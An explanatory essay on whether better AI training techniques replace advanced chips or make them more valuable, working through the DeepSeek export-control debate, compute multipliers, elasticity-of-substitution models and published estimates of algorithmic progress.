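# Does algorithmic know-how replace AI chips or make them more valuable?

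## The question and the terms it uses

Developers of large AI systems depend on specialised processors, called AI chips, and on algorithmic know-how, the techniques that determine how much they can do with those chips. Whether know-how replaces chips or makes them more valuable became a public dispute in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones on some tasks at a far lower reported cost.

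Some observers concluded that a better technique can replace chips. A developer who learns to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation needs a tenth of the hardware, so a company with few chips can catch up with one that has many. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, made this argument within days of the release. It argues that engineers who cannot get more chips look for ways to use the ones they have, while American companies with plenty feel less pressure to economise. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?*, a Polish analysis from November 2026, follows the same reasoning.

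Others drew the opposite lesson. If a technique doubles what each chip achieves, the owner of ten thousand chips gains the equivalent of another ten thousand, and the owner of a million gains another million. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argued that a more capable model is worth so much that developers spend whatever a technique saves on training a better one. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American developer with access to a very large number of chips and a stake in the answer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion from small training experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, finding that past progress in algorithms has favoured the builders with the most processing power.

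This second claim is often confused with a related one about total demand for chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, responded to DeepSeek by invoking the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century British economist, had noticed that when people learned to use a resource more efficiently, they tended to use more of it in total. Another Fortune article (2025) explained that this requires demand to be elastic, meaning that a lower price brings in so many new purchases that total use rises. Nadella could be right about how many chips the world buys whether or not the developer with fewer chips closes the gap.

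### Chips, clusters and three uses of compute

Most current AI models are neural networks, in which a very large set of numbers, called weights, determines what the model does. Training adjusts the weights, using large amounts of data, until the model performs well. Training and running a model both require an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and AI chips do many of these calculations at once. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. "Compute" means either this work or the chips that do it.

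One chip is far too slow for a large model, so developers connect thousands of them in a data centre and operate them as a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million.

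Developers use compute for experiments, final training and inference. Experiments are small and medium training runs that test ideas, the generation of artificial training data, and the training of models that are never released. Final training produces a released model, and inference is running that model to answer users. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. They put the share at roughly 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. These are shares of spending, and the uncertainty is wide. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation. Even so, a technique that halves the cost of final training affects only a minority of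 R&D compute spending, and inference is a further expense. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference.

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that also requires inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a grader scores each one. The developer then adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the rollouts is inference, and adjusting the weights is training.

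### Capability rises in steps

Within the range that developers have explored, more training compute gives better models, with capability rising by roughly the same amount each time effective compute (defined below) grows by the same factor. In Amodei's made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase adds 20 points, but the first costs an extra $9 million and the second an extra $90 million.

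If the pattern holds, each additional dollar spent on compute adds less capability than the one before it, and a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute and the same techniques is one step behind whether the two are spending millions or billions. The pattern is a straight line on a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models the results of many AI tests in this form.

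The regularity holds most reliably for direct measures of performance, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish such performance from capabilities, such as the ability to solve a coding problem, which may appear abruptly as performance improves. Gains from extra compute can also level off. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which extra compute could improve them only slightly.

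### Know-how and how researchers measure it

Algorithmic know-how is everything that lets a given amount of compute achieve more. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since a newsletter post from Epoch AI suggests that much of the recent gain may come from better data. Algorithmic know-how can be divided into four forms.

A published idea is open to anyone who can read the paper. The standard example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers described in 2017. Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used amounts of data and compute similar to what people already had. An unpublished recipe is the combination of design, data and settings that a company keeps to itself. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms for GPT-2 in 2019, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 disclosed almost none of this. Recipes still spread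 through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs, according to Pilz and colleagues.

Data methods are ways of choosing or making the material a model learns from. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of its parent model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. This saving was possible only because BERT had already been trained.

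The last kind of know-how is engineering skill, which people acquire largely by practice. Keeping thousands of connected chips busy is difficult because they must constantly exchange results, and the slowest link holds up the rest. Denain and Wu assume in their cost estimates that chips run at 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed during the main phase of training. A team at the top of that range gets more than twice as much work out of the same cluster as a team at the bottom.

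Researchers compare all four forms using the compute multiplier, which is the compute an old technique needs divided by the compute a new one needs to match it. Academic papers usually call this "compute-equivalent gain". In Amodei's example, a technique with a multiplier of 2 produces the 40% model for $5 million instead of $10 million. He reports that frontier companies, those building the most capable systems, often find multipliers of around 1.2, sometimes 2, and very occasionally 10. Effective compute is physical compute times the multiplier, so a run of 10 trillion trillion FLOP with a twofold technique counts as 20 trillion trillion.

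A single multiplier is convenient, but it can hide how a technique's savings change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues define the multiplier as a function of compute, because a technique that saves a factor of 3 in a small run may save a factor of 3 or of 30 in a large one. A scale-invariant technique saves the same factor at every size, which moves the whole line on the chart sideways. A scale-dependent technique tilts the line, so the benefit grows with the size of the run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a deliberately extreme version of scale dependence, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to make use of them. If compute stops growing in that model, capability eventually stops rising too, no matter how much the algorithms improve.

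### Reaching a fixed capability, or staying at a moving frontier

People who disagree about whether efficiency helps the developer with fewer chips are sometimes answering different questions. Some are asking whether that developer can now do what the leader did two years ago, and others whether it can do what the leader does today.

Pilz and colleagues name the two effects. The *access effect* is the fall over time in the cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. The *performance effect* is the rise in what a given budget achieves, which also benefits the developer with the largest budget. In their model, the biggest spender reaches a new capability first. Medium-sized companies reach it later, and individuals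 eventually do too, by which time the biggest spender has more advanced ones.

A small calculation with invented figures shows how much the two questions can differ. Suppose one developer has 10 units of compute, another has 100, and a new technique has a multiplier of 4 for the smaller developer.

| Who gets the technique | Small developer's effective compute | Large developer's effective compute | Leader's advantage |
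|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 100 | 10 times |
| Both, same multiplier at every scale | 40 | 400 | 10 times |
| Only the small developer | 40 | 100 | 2.5 times |
| Both, but the multiplier is 8 at the larger scale | 40 | 800 | 20 times |

With the technique, the small developer has 40 units of effective compute in all three cases, so it can train the same model in each. If what matters is reaching some fixed ability, the cases are identical. But the leader has between 2.5 and 20 times as much effective compute, depending on whether it also has the technique and whether the multiplier grows with scale. The two camps disagree on these factual questions.

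Pilz and colleagues simplify their model at first by assuming that every developer's spending stays constant, that everyone has equal access to improvements, and that nobody uses an AI model someone else has trained. They later relax each assumption. In practice, leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and kept techniques private, which widens the gap between them and their followers. Some have also published their models' weights, which lets followers skip the training cost.

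Which question matters depends on what one is worried about. Someone who fears that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon cares about a fixed capability, and any fall in its cost is bad news however far the frontier has advanced. A company competing for customers, or a government worried about military advantage, mostly cares about how far it is ahead of or behind its rivals. That gap matters less for a task with a performance ceiling, because the follower eventually reaches the ceiling too. It matters more in contests such as algorithmic trading, where being slightly better than the opponent can be worth a great deal.

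### Chip controls

A chip control is a government limit on selling, or giving access to, advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The definition includes access because a developer can rent chips in another country without owning any. American rules aimed at China have covered such remote use since November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Know-how controls instead try to keep techniques from a rival, through secrecy, laboratory security, export rules on technology or limits on where people may work.

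Sastry and colleagues explain why governments tend to focus on controlling hardware. Large clusters fill big data centres and draw a lot of power, so they are hard to hide. Chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold and officials can count, and a handful of firms dominate several key steps in making them. Ideas, data and trained models are much harder to restrict, because copying them costs almost nothing and the owner keeps the original.

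How much chip controls achieve depends on how know-how and chips combine. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a set of scenarios for American policy by the research firm Rhodium Group, strict enforcement raises American compute in 2027 from 6 times China's to 12 times. In theory, a technique as useful as doubling compute would cancel that gain if only Chinese developers had it. If American developers had it too, the lead would stay at 12 times, or be effectively larger if the technique worked better at larger scale.

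The table and the Rhodium arithmetic both take techniques as given. The Brookings commentary suggests that export controls may themselves lead to new techniques, because a chip shortage gives engineers a reason to look for them. Amodei rejects this account of DeepSeek. He cites a report, which he could not confirm, that the company had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and guesses that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had. If he is right, DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about what engineers can do when chips are really scarce.

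## What economic theory says about ideas and chips as inputs

Economists call the things that go into making a product its inputs, and they ask how far more of one can make up for less of another. For AI, most models start from a short equation for effective compute:

E = A × K

Here K is physical compute and A is the compute multiplier of the techniques in use, relative to some older technique. Whitfill and Wu (2025) write the compute used to run AI models this way in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, defines A for training as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability, so A doubles when that compute halves.

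A developer who wants to reach a fixed E needs K = E / A, so any improvement in A cuts the chips it needs by the same factor. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Someone who only wants another GPT-2 can now use one chip where they once needed 700, so for that person know-how has almost completely replaced chips.

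Now suppose the developer already uses every chip it has and is considering buying another. One more unit of K adds A units of E, so a technique that doubles A also doubles what the extra chip contributes. The same equation therefore implies both that know-how replaces chips, because fewer are needed to reach a given E, and that it makes chips more valuable, because each additional chip adds more E. Saying more requires knowing who holds A, whether A changes with K, and what the extra E is worth.

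### How easily one input replaces another

The usual measure of replaceability is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a producer who wants to keep costs down will use about σ% more of it relative to the other. The standard way to build this into a model is the constant-elasticity production function, which Whitfill and Wu use:

F = [γX^r + (1 − γ)Y^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

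X and Y are the amounts of the two inputs, F is output, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on X. At σ = 1 the exponent r is zero and the formula is undefined, so economists use its limit, F = X^γ × Y^(1−γ), the Cobb–Douglas function.

The table shows output when the two inputs have equal weight, X stays at 1 and Y becomes abundant.

| σ | Output at Y = 1 | Output at Y = 100 | Output at Y = 10,000 |
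|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 1 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

If the elasticity of substitution between two inputs (σ) is above 1, more of one can make up for a shortage of the other indefinitely. If σ is below 1, the scarce input alone sets a ceiling on output, and beyond a certain point more of the other input adds almost nothing. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but each additional unit of the plentiful input adds less output than the one before.

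The equation E = A × K is a Cobb–Douglas function with an exponent of 1 on each input, so doubling both quadruples E. Its elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1. Writing effective compute as a product therefore assumes the borderline case between substitutes and complements, which helps explain why both camps are comfortable with the equation. The extreme model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which better algorithms stop helping once training compute runs short, behaves like a function with σ = 0.

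Some of the disagreement about σ is about a different pair of inputs, research compute and cognitive labour (the thinking that people or AI systems do). Whitfill and Wu use the constant-elasticity function to describe how these inputs produce know-how. The two might be substitutes, because careful researchers can choose and design their experiments better and so run fewer of them, or complements, because somebody eventually has to test an idea at scale. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at about 2.6 with one version of their model and about zero with another, so the theory has no agreed value for it.

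The version that gives the low figure measures research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it allows, which is research compute divided by the compute that a frontier training run uses (with an allowance for what researchers can learn from smaller runs). A technique that doubles the work each chip does doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the number of experiments stays the same. If this is the right way to think about research, know-how lets a chip do more training but does not relieve a shortage of near-frontier experiments.

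### Three meanings of "complement"

People who call know-how and chips complements may mean any of three things. The two are *bottleneck complements* if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, so that a shortage of one limits what the other can do. They are *marginal complements*, which economists call Edgeworth complements, if having more of one raises the marginal product of the other, meaning the extra output from one more unit of it. They are *demand complements* if people buy more chips as techniques improve.

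Two inputs can be marginal complements without being bottleneck complements. In the σ = 2 row of the table, X and Y are good substitutes, yet a small increase in X adds output at a rate of 0.5 per unit when Y is 1 and 2.75 per unit when Y is 100. In a constant-elasticity function with two inputs, more of one always raises the marginal product of the other, unless they are perfect substitutes. With a third input, this can fail. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), companies use labour, AI capital and ordinary physical capital. Labour and AI capital have an elasticity of 2, but more AI capital still raises wages if the elasticity between physical capital and the other two together is above roughly 0.67. Below that, physical capital is so much of a bottleneck that more AI capital lowers wages.

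Know-how (A) and chips (K) are marginal complements in E = A × K, because an extra chip adds A units of effective compute. But developers want effective compute for the value of the model they can train with it, V(E). Suppose that each tenfold increase in E brings the same gain in capability, as in Amodei's example, and that each gain is worth the same amount of money. If a developer with 10,000 chips buys another 1,000, effective compute rises by 10%, and the model's value rises by the same amount whether A is 1 or 4. Raising A from 1 to 4 therefore makes the developer better off without making the extra chips more valuable.

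In general, whether better techniques raise or lower the value of another chip depends on E × V′(E), where V′(E) is the value of one more unit of effective compute. A 1% increase in E is worth about a hundredth of this quantity. If the quantity grows with E, each further doubling of effective compute is worth more than the last, and better techniques raise the value of another chip. If it shrinks, better techniques lower that value. A developer who can buy chips at a price p will keep buying until A × V′(E) = p. Multiplying both sides by K shows that its total spending on chips is also E × V′(E). So for this developer, techniques and chips are demand complements exactly when they are marginal complements in value.

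*DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the American think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, uses an analogy that depends on this condition. It argues that if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times farther on the same petrol, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. That is right if people respond by driving more than ten times as far. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* takes the same side on AI, but it reports that better fuel economy in cars has tended to cut costs without raising total use. The analogy might still have held in Ford's day, when most people did not own a car.

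Whether a more efficient technique raises or lowers chip use depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the technique cuts the chips needed per purchase to 1/m of what they were, and sellers cut prices in proportion, purchases grow by a factor of m^ε and chip use changes by a factor of m^(ε − 1). *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates elasticities just above 1 from the prices that companies charge software developers for access to language models. At an elasticity of 1.1, doubling efficiency would raise chip use by only 7%. The paper's best estimate comes from daily price differences between companies that host the same model, so some of the response is customers moving from one host to another. The market as a whole should respond less in the short run, but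 over several years it could respond more, as people build products that were too expensive before.

Epoch AI also uses σ, but here it is the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy. If it is above 1, cheaper AI attracts a growing share of spending. Know-how and chips are therefore demand complements, in the sense of a rising share of the economy, only if AI is a substitute for other things, above all human labour, so "complement" and "substitute" can both describe the same case.

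### A leader with ten units and a rival with one

None of the three meanings directly concerns the distance between two developers. For that, divide one developer's effective compute by the other's:

gap = (A of leader / A of rival) × (K of leader / K of rival)

The table assumes the same tenfold difference in compute as the earlier example, with 10 units for the leader and 1 for the rival, and a technique with a multiplier of 4. The last column converts the gap into test points, using Amodei's made-up slope of 20 points for each tenfold increase.

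| Who holds the technique | Leader's E | Rival's E | Gap | Points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Both | 40 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Rival alone | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Leader alone | 40 | 1 | 40 | 32 |
| Both, with a gain that grows with compute | 71 | 4 | 17.8 | 25 |

In the last row the multiplier is 4 × K^0.25, so the rival gets 4 and the leader gets 4 × 10^0.25, or about 7.1. Effective compute is then proportional to K^1.25, which turns a tenfold lead in chips into a lead of about 17.8 and a hundredfold lead into about 316. The exponent of 0.25 is only an illustration. This case matters because *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining (the main, early phase of training) to techniques whose multiplier grows with K.

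In the same notation, the Brookings argument is that A rises as K falls, because scarcity breeds new techniques. For the controls to leave a developer with more effective compute, halving K would have to more than double A. The developer would also have to keep the technique to itself, since a leader who learned of it could apply it to ten times as many chips. It is much easier to believe that scarcity prompts inventions that recover part of the loss, but this would make the controls less effective than they appear, not make them backfire.

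A developer with much less compute than the leader can trail it by only a short time, even if the compute gap never narrows. Epoch AI estimates that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance falls by about a factor of 3 a year. If both developers' chips stay constant and both get every technique, a rival with a tenth of the compute reaches the leader's present level in about 2.1 years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025, counting improvements made after pretraining. At those rates the rival would be only seven to ten months behind, though the leader would still have ten times as much effective compute throughout. Matching last year's best model within months therefore shows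 how fast techniques are improving, but very little about whether the follower is closing the gap in effective compute.

### Who reaches a capability first

Pilz and colleagues make the case for the leader in more general terms. They model performance as p = f(b), where b is the developer's compute budget and f is the state of the art in algorithms. Over time f improves, so the same budget yields better performance. On a chart of performance against investment, the access effect is the curve's shift to the left and the performance effect is its shift upwards. Both describe the same movement, measured horizontally or vertically, so a technique cannot normally bring one without the other.

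If every developer is on the same curve of capability against investment, and that curve slopes upwards, the largest investor will have the highest capability and will reach each new level first.

The model does not determine the size of the lead. It assumes only that progress puts the new curve above the old one at every budget, and the paper states that its charts make no claim about slopes. The gap could widen, as in the last row of the table above, or shrink. So the model supports the claim that an efficiency gain does not put a smaller developer in the lead if that developer shares it with everyone, but it does not show how much a given lead in chips is worth.

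Reaching a capability first can be worth a lot when it appears suddenly. A language model that cannot write coherent sentences is useless as a chatbot, so a company that is alone in crossing that threshold has a temporary monopoly. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller companies to specialise in the meantime, citing models that were much weaker than GPT-4 overall but better at particular jobs, for example in finance.

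Compute still has value when model performance reaches a ceiling and followers catch up, because a developer with more compute can run more copies of an equally good model, or run them faster. The leader may also keep its customers for reasons unrelated to quality, such as having built its model into products they already use.

### What happens to the savings

The result in the example with the leader and the rival depends heavily on the simplifying assumption that spending stays constant. Suppose both get the fourfold technique, but the leader decides that its current model is good enough and sells three-quarters of its chips. Its remaining 2.5 units give it an effective compute of 10, the same as before. The rival's effective compute is 4, so the gap falls to a factor of 2.5, the same as if only the rival had the technique.

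In a January 2025 essay, Amodei instead expects developers to reinvest the savings. He gives two versions of the argument. In one, companies put the savings into a smarter model and spend as much as they had planned. In the other, a better technique leads them to spend more. In the terms above, spending stays the same if each doubling of effective compute is worth as much as the last, and rises if it is worth more. Constant spending is enough to preserve the leader's advantage. It is also what would naturally happen if a developer were already spending all the money it could raise, since a more efficient technique would then improve the model without reducing spending.

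Figures from Pilz and colleagues fit this account. Two years after OpenAI released GPT-3, which had cost at least $4.6 million to train, Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4 rather than training cheaper copies of GPT-3. This is one company over a few years, when investors were eager to pay for larger models, so it does not show that companies would keep reinvesting if investors lost confidence.

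Epoch AI adds that some innovations give developers more reason to reinvest than others. Distillation mostly produces an access effect. But the main design changes in DeepSeek's V3 model should continue to help in training runs larger than anyone has attempted, which makes those runs a better investment. On this view, DeepSeek's techniques were among the most likely to benefit companies with more chips.

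Amodei allows an exception. When a new training method appears, developers have not yet spent much on it, and raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million can bring huge gains. Any well-funded company can afford that, so owning more chips makes little difference for a while. Amodei thought that reinforcement learning for reasoning was at this stage in early 2025, and that this was why DeepSeek could match OpenAI's first reasoning model. He expected the stage to end as everyone scaled up. If he was right, a smaller developer's best opportunity comes just after a change of method, and frequent changes would let it do better than the table suggests.

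### Where the leader's advantage could run out

Both arguments hold only while the next step in capability remains valuable, and the history of ordinary computing shows that this can change. According to Epoch AI, the cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers still rose for most of that time, from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, and then the share fell. Epoch AI suggests that demand became saturated, since someone who already owns a good phone has little use for a second one. If AI stalled at roughly the level of a good chatbot, and most people already had one, halving the compute it needs would mainly reduce the number of chips in use.

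Epoch AI expects AI to be an exception to this pattern because it might do a large part of the work that people are now paid for. Wages account for about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware for about 0.6%, so spending on hardware has room to grow a hundredfold. This argument applies to systems with much wider abilities than those available when Epoch AI made it, and it relies on the assumption that further scaling will produce them.

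Evidence from the existing market is mixed. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of matching the best models of 2023 has fallen by a factor of about a thousand, while the average price customers pay has stayed roughly constant. This suggests that customers mostly use falling prices to buy better models. A later version of the study, quoted in the German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reports that the typical score of the models in use, weighted by usage, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. But demand for quality varies widely. Programmers use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play choose much weaker ones. Even at the 90th percentile of usage, models are well below the best available, so a follower's model is good enough for many customers.

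So the leader's advantage is safest in uses such as programming, where customers keep paying for improvements, and weakest where a fixed standard is enough. A lead may also give little protection against misuse. Pilz and colleagues point out that a highly capable protein model may still fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model.

### Efficiency when the number of chips is fixed

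The discussion so far has taken developers' know-how as given. But if AI systems do a growing share of AI research, chips help produce know-how, which makes the chips more productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether this loop could keep accelerating without additional chips or human researchers.

The model divides AI research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much research work each unit of compute supplies on the tasks AI can do. Effective compute is again efficiency multiplied by the number of chips, but here the chips are those running AI researchers, and Tadepalli holds the number of chips constant. The tasks are bottleneck complements, with σ set at 0.61 in the main calculation.

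Under these assumptions, greater AI capability and greater efficiency cannot replace each other. Greater capability spreads the same chips over more tasks, and only greater efficiency adds to the supply of AI labour. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited effective compute raises research output to only about six times what the human researchers could produce alone, because people still have to do the other half. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. If AI can do nearly everything but the chips do the work of only two researchers for each human researcher, output cannot exceed three times the human level.

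For progress to accelerate indefinitely, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both efficiency and the limit set by the remaining human tasks (capability). Tadepalli estimates these returns from recent data at 1.07 doublings for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are noisy and come from different periods. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, since efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of simulations. In the model, holding returns to efficiency at or below 1 would prevent an indefinite acceleration. At the central estimate, that means lowering them by only about 6%.

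In this model, efficiency replaces chips one for one in supplying AI researchers, which is the best case for the view that know-how can make up for scarce hardware. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments and training. If the number of frontier-scale experiments limits research, as in one version of Whitfill and Wu's model, the loop would slow down sooner. Cunningham and colleagues are also more cautious. They calculate that progress would sustain itself only if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual effect since the arrival of AI coding agents at about 9%, though rising.

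## What statistical estimates from models and laboratories show

Companies rarely publish how much compute their techniques save, so researchers estimate the growth of the compute multiplier from data on existing models. For each model, they need its training compute, a measure of its capability, and its release date. Companies often keep training compute secret, and most capability tests become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare models over long periods.

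### Reading progress from the record

The simpler method is to choose a score, list the models that reached it, and track how the compute needed falls over time. If reaching the score took 100 units of compute in 2023 and 10 units in 2025, software improved by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach.

Few models get any given score, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, used roughly a fifth of the training compute and performed about as well. If that improvement were repeated every month for a year, the total would be 5^12, or about 244 million times. Ho therefore uses the median across many scores. The choice of score alone can also change estimates by about a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* showed that better techniques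 look unimportant when the target is easy, because older models soon reach it with extra compute. When the target is hard, techniques seem to explain almost everything, because an old model might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it.

The alternative is to assume an equation that links compute, capability and date, and find the values that fit the record best. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from a known equation for language models:

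L = c₀ + c₁/N^α + c₂/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting the next word, N is its number of weights and D is the amount of training data. The exponents α and β set how quickly the error falls as N and D grow, respectively, and c₀ is the error that would remain however large both became. The estimate accounts for time by replacing N with N × e^(nt) and D with D × e^(dt), where t is the number of years since a reference date. A later model then behaves as if it had more weights and more training data than it really does. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d on top of any growth in chips.

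"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tests about 90 versions of an equation relating a model's error to its training compute, using language models from 2012 to 2023, and selects one that did well at predicting models left out of the fit. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, which is a factor of about 2.7 a year. The paper also finds that growth in compute contributed more to performance over the period than better techniques did.

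Next-word error is a narrow measure, so Ho and four co-authors built a broader one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model one number for capability and each test one number for difficulty. A model's predicted score is 50% when the two numbers are equal, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. However, a single capability number doesn't reflect specialisation. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

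### Three times a year, or ten

The table gives the main estimates, most of them as Ho lists them in his review. The third row is Aaron Scher's MIRI study. The last column, calculated from the estimates, gives the time until a fixed capability needs a tenth of the chips it needs today.

| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year | Stated range | Time to a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
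| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× | 15 months |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 16× (median) | 2× to 200×, around a best guess of 20× | 10 months |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10× (best guess) | 2× to 50× | 12 months |

The 2024 figure is now mostly of historical interest. Its range was originally about 1.8× to 6× but became much wider when Ho's team recalculated it with newer data. The 2025 study's estimate is not much more certain, since two other ways of analysing the same kind of data gave 10× and 20× instead of 6×. Three of the four rows also share a lead author, so they do not independently confirm one another.

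Ho's 10× is a judgement, and he admits it might change from one day to the next. He raised his estimate partly because older estimates largely miss improvements made after pretraining, such as training models to reason. Companies publish too little about the compute they use at that stage for anyone to fit a trend. The one regular figure he found is Anthropic's 3× a year, which the company calls an informal estimate and does not explain. However, companies may tune models to do well on tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

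Ho gets a lower estimate by comparing two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From the general relationship between compute and MMLU scores, he estimates that efficiency improved 2× to 5× a year. He is also uneasy about what his own estimate of 10× a year implies. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model should be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar. Better training data could explain part of the difference, as could techniques that help larger models more.

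The most sceptical account is *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose writer admits to having no experience of training language models. It estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer, total less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. As a check, the essay uses nanochat, a small training project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, about 600 times the $73 it costs to train nanochat. The writer suggests that this fall could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning method, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips and 8 from better data. Without the hardware, that leaves a factor of 100 in seven years, or 1.9× a year. The four factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, but the total itself limits how fast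 software can have improved for a model of this size.

The essay also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed, buys many more, and finds that the larger cluster manages only 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5× improvement in software. An outsider who multiplies that by the growth in chips would count the gain twice, because the growth in chips already assumes that the larger cluster runs at 60%.

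Even at a low estimate of 1.9× a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls to a tenth in about three and a half years. None of the estimates shows whether developers with more chips gain more from the same techniques, because the equations use one level of technique for all developers in a given year.

### When good techniques and big budgets go together

Whitfill (2025) challenges that assumption in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Some developers have better methods than others, but the data do not record the difference, and developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. A statistical fit then mixes up the effects of compute and techniques.

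An example with invented figures shows how large the error can be. Suppose budgets grow fourfold a year and the fit estimates software progress at 3× a year. If developers with ten times the compute in any given year also tend to have techniques 1.8 times as good, the fit attributes some of the benefit of those techniques to compute. It therefore attributes too much of the improvement over time to growing budgets, and the true rate of software progress is about 5.6× a year. If their techniques tend to be 1.8 times worse, the error is reversed and the true rate is only about 1.6×.

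Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his 2024 paper, and reports that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. If that slowdown applies to the exponential rate, growth of 3× a year becomes about 1.13× a year. Software would then take about 19 years to make up for a tenfold shortage of chips, instead of about two.

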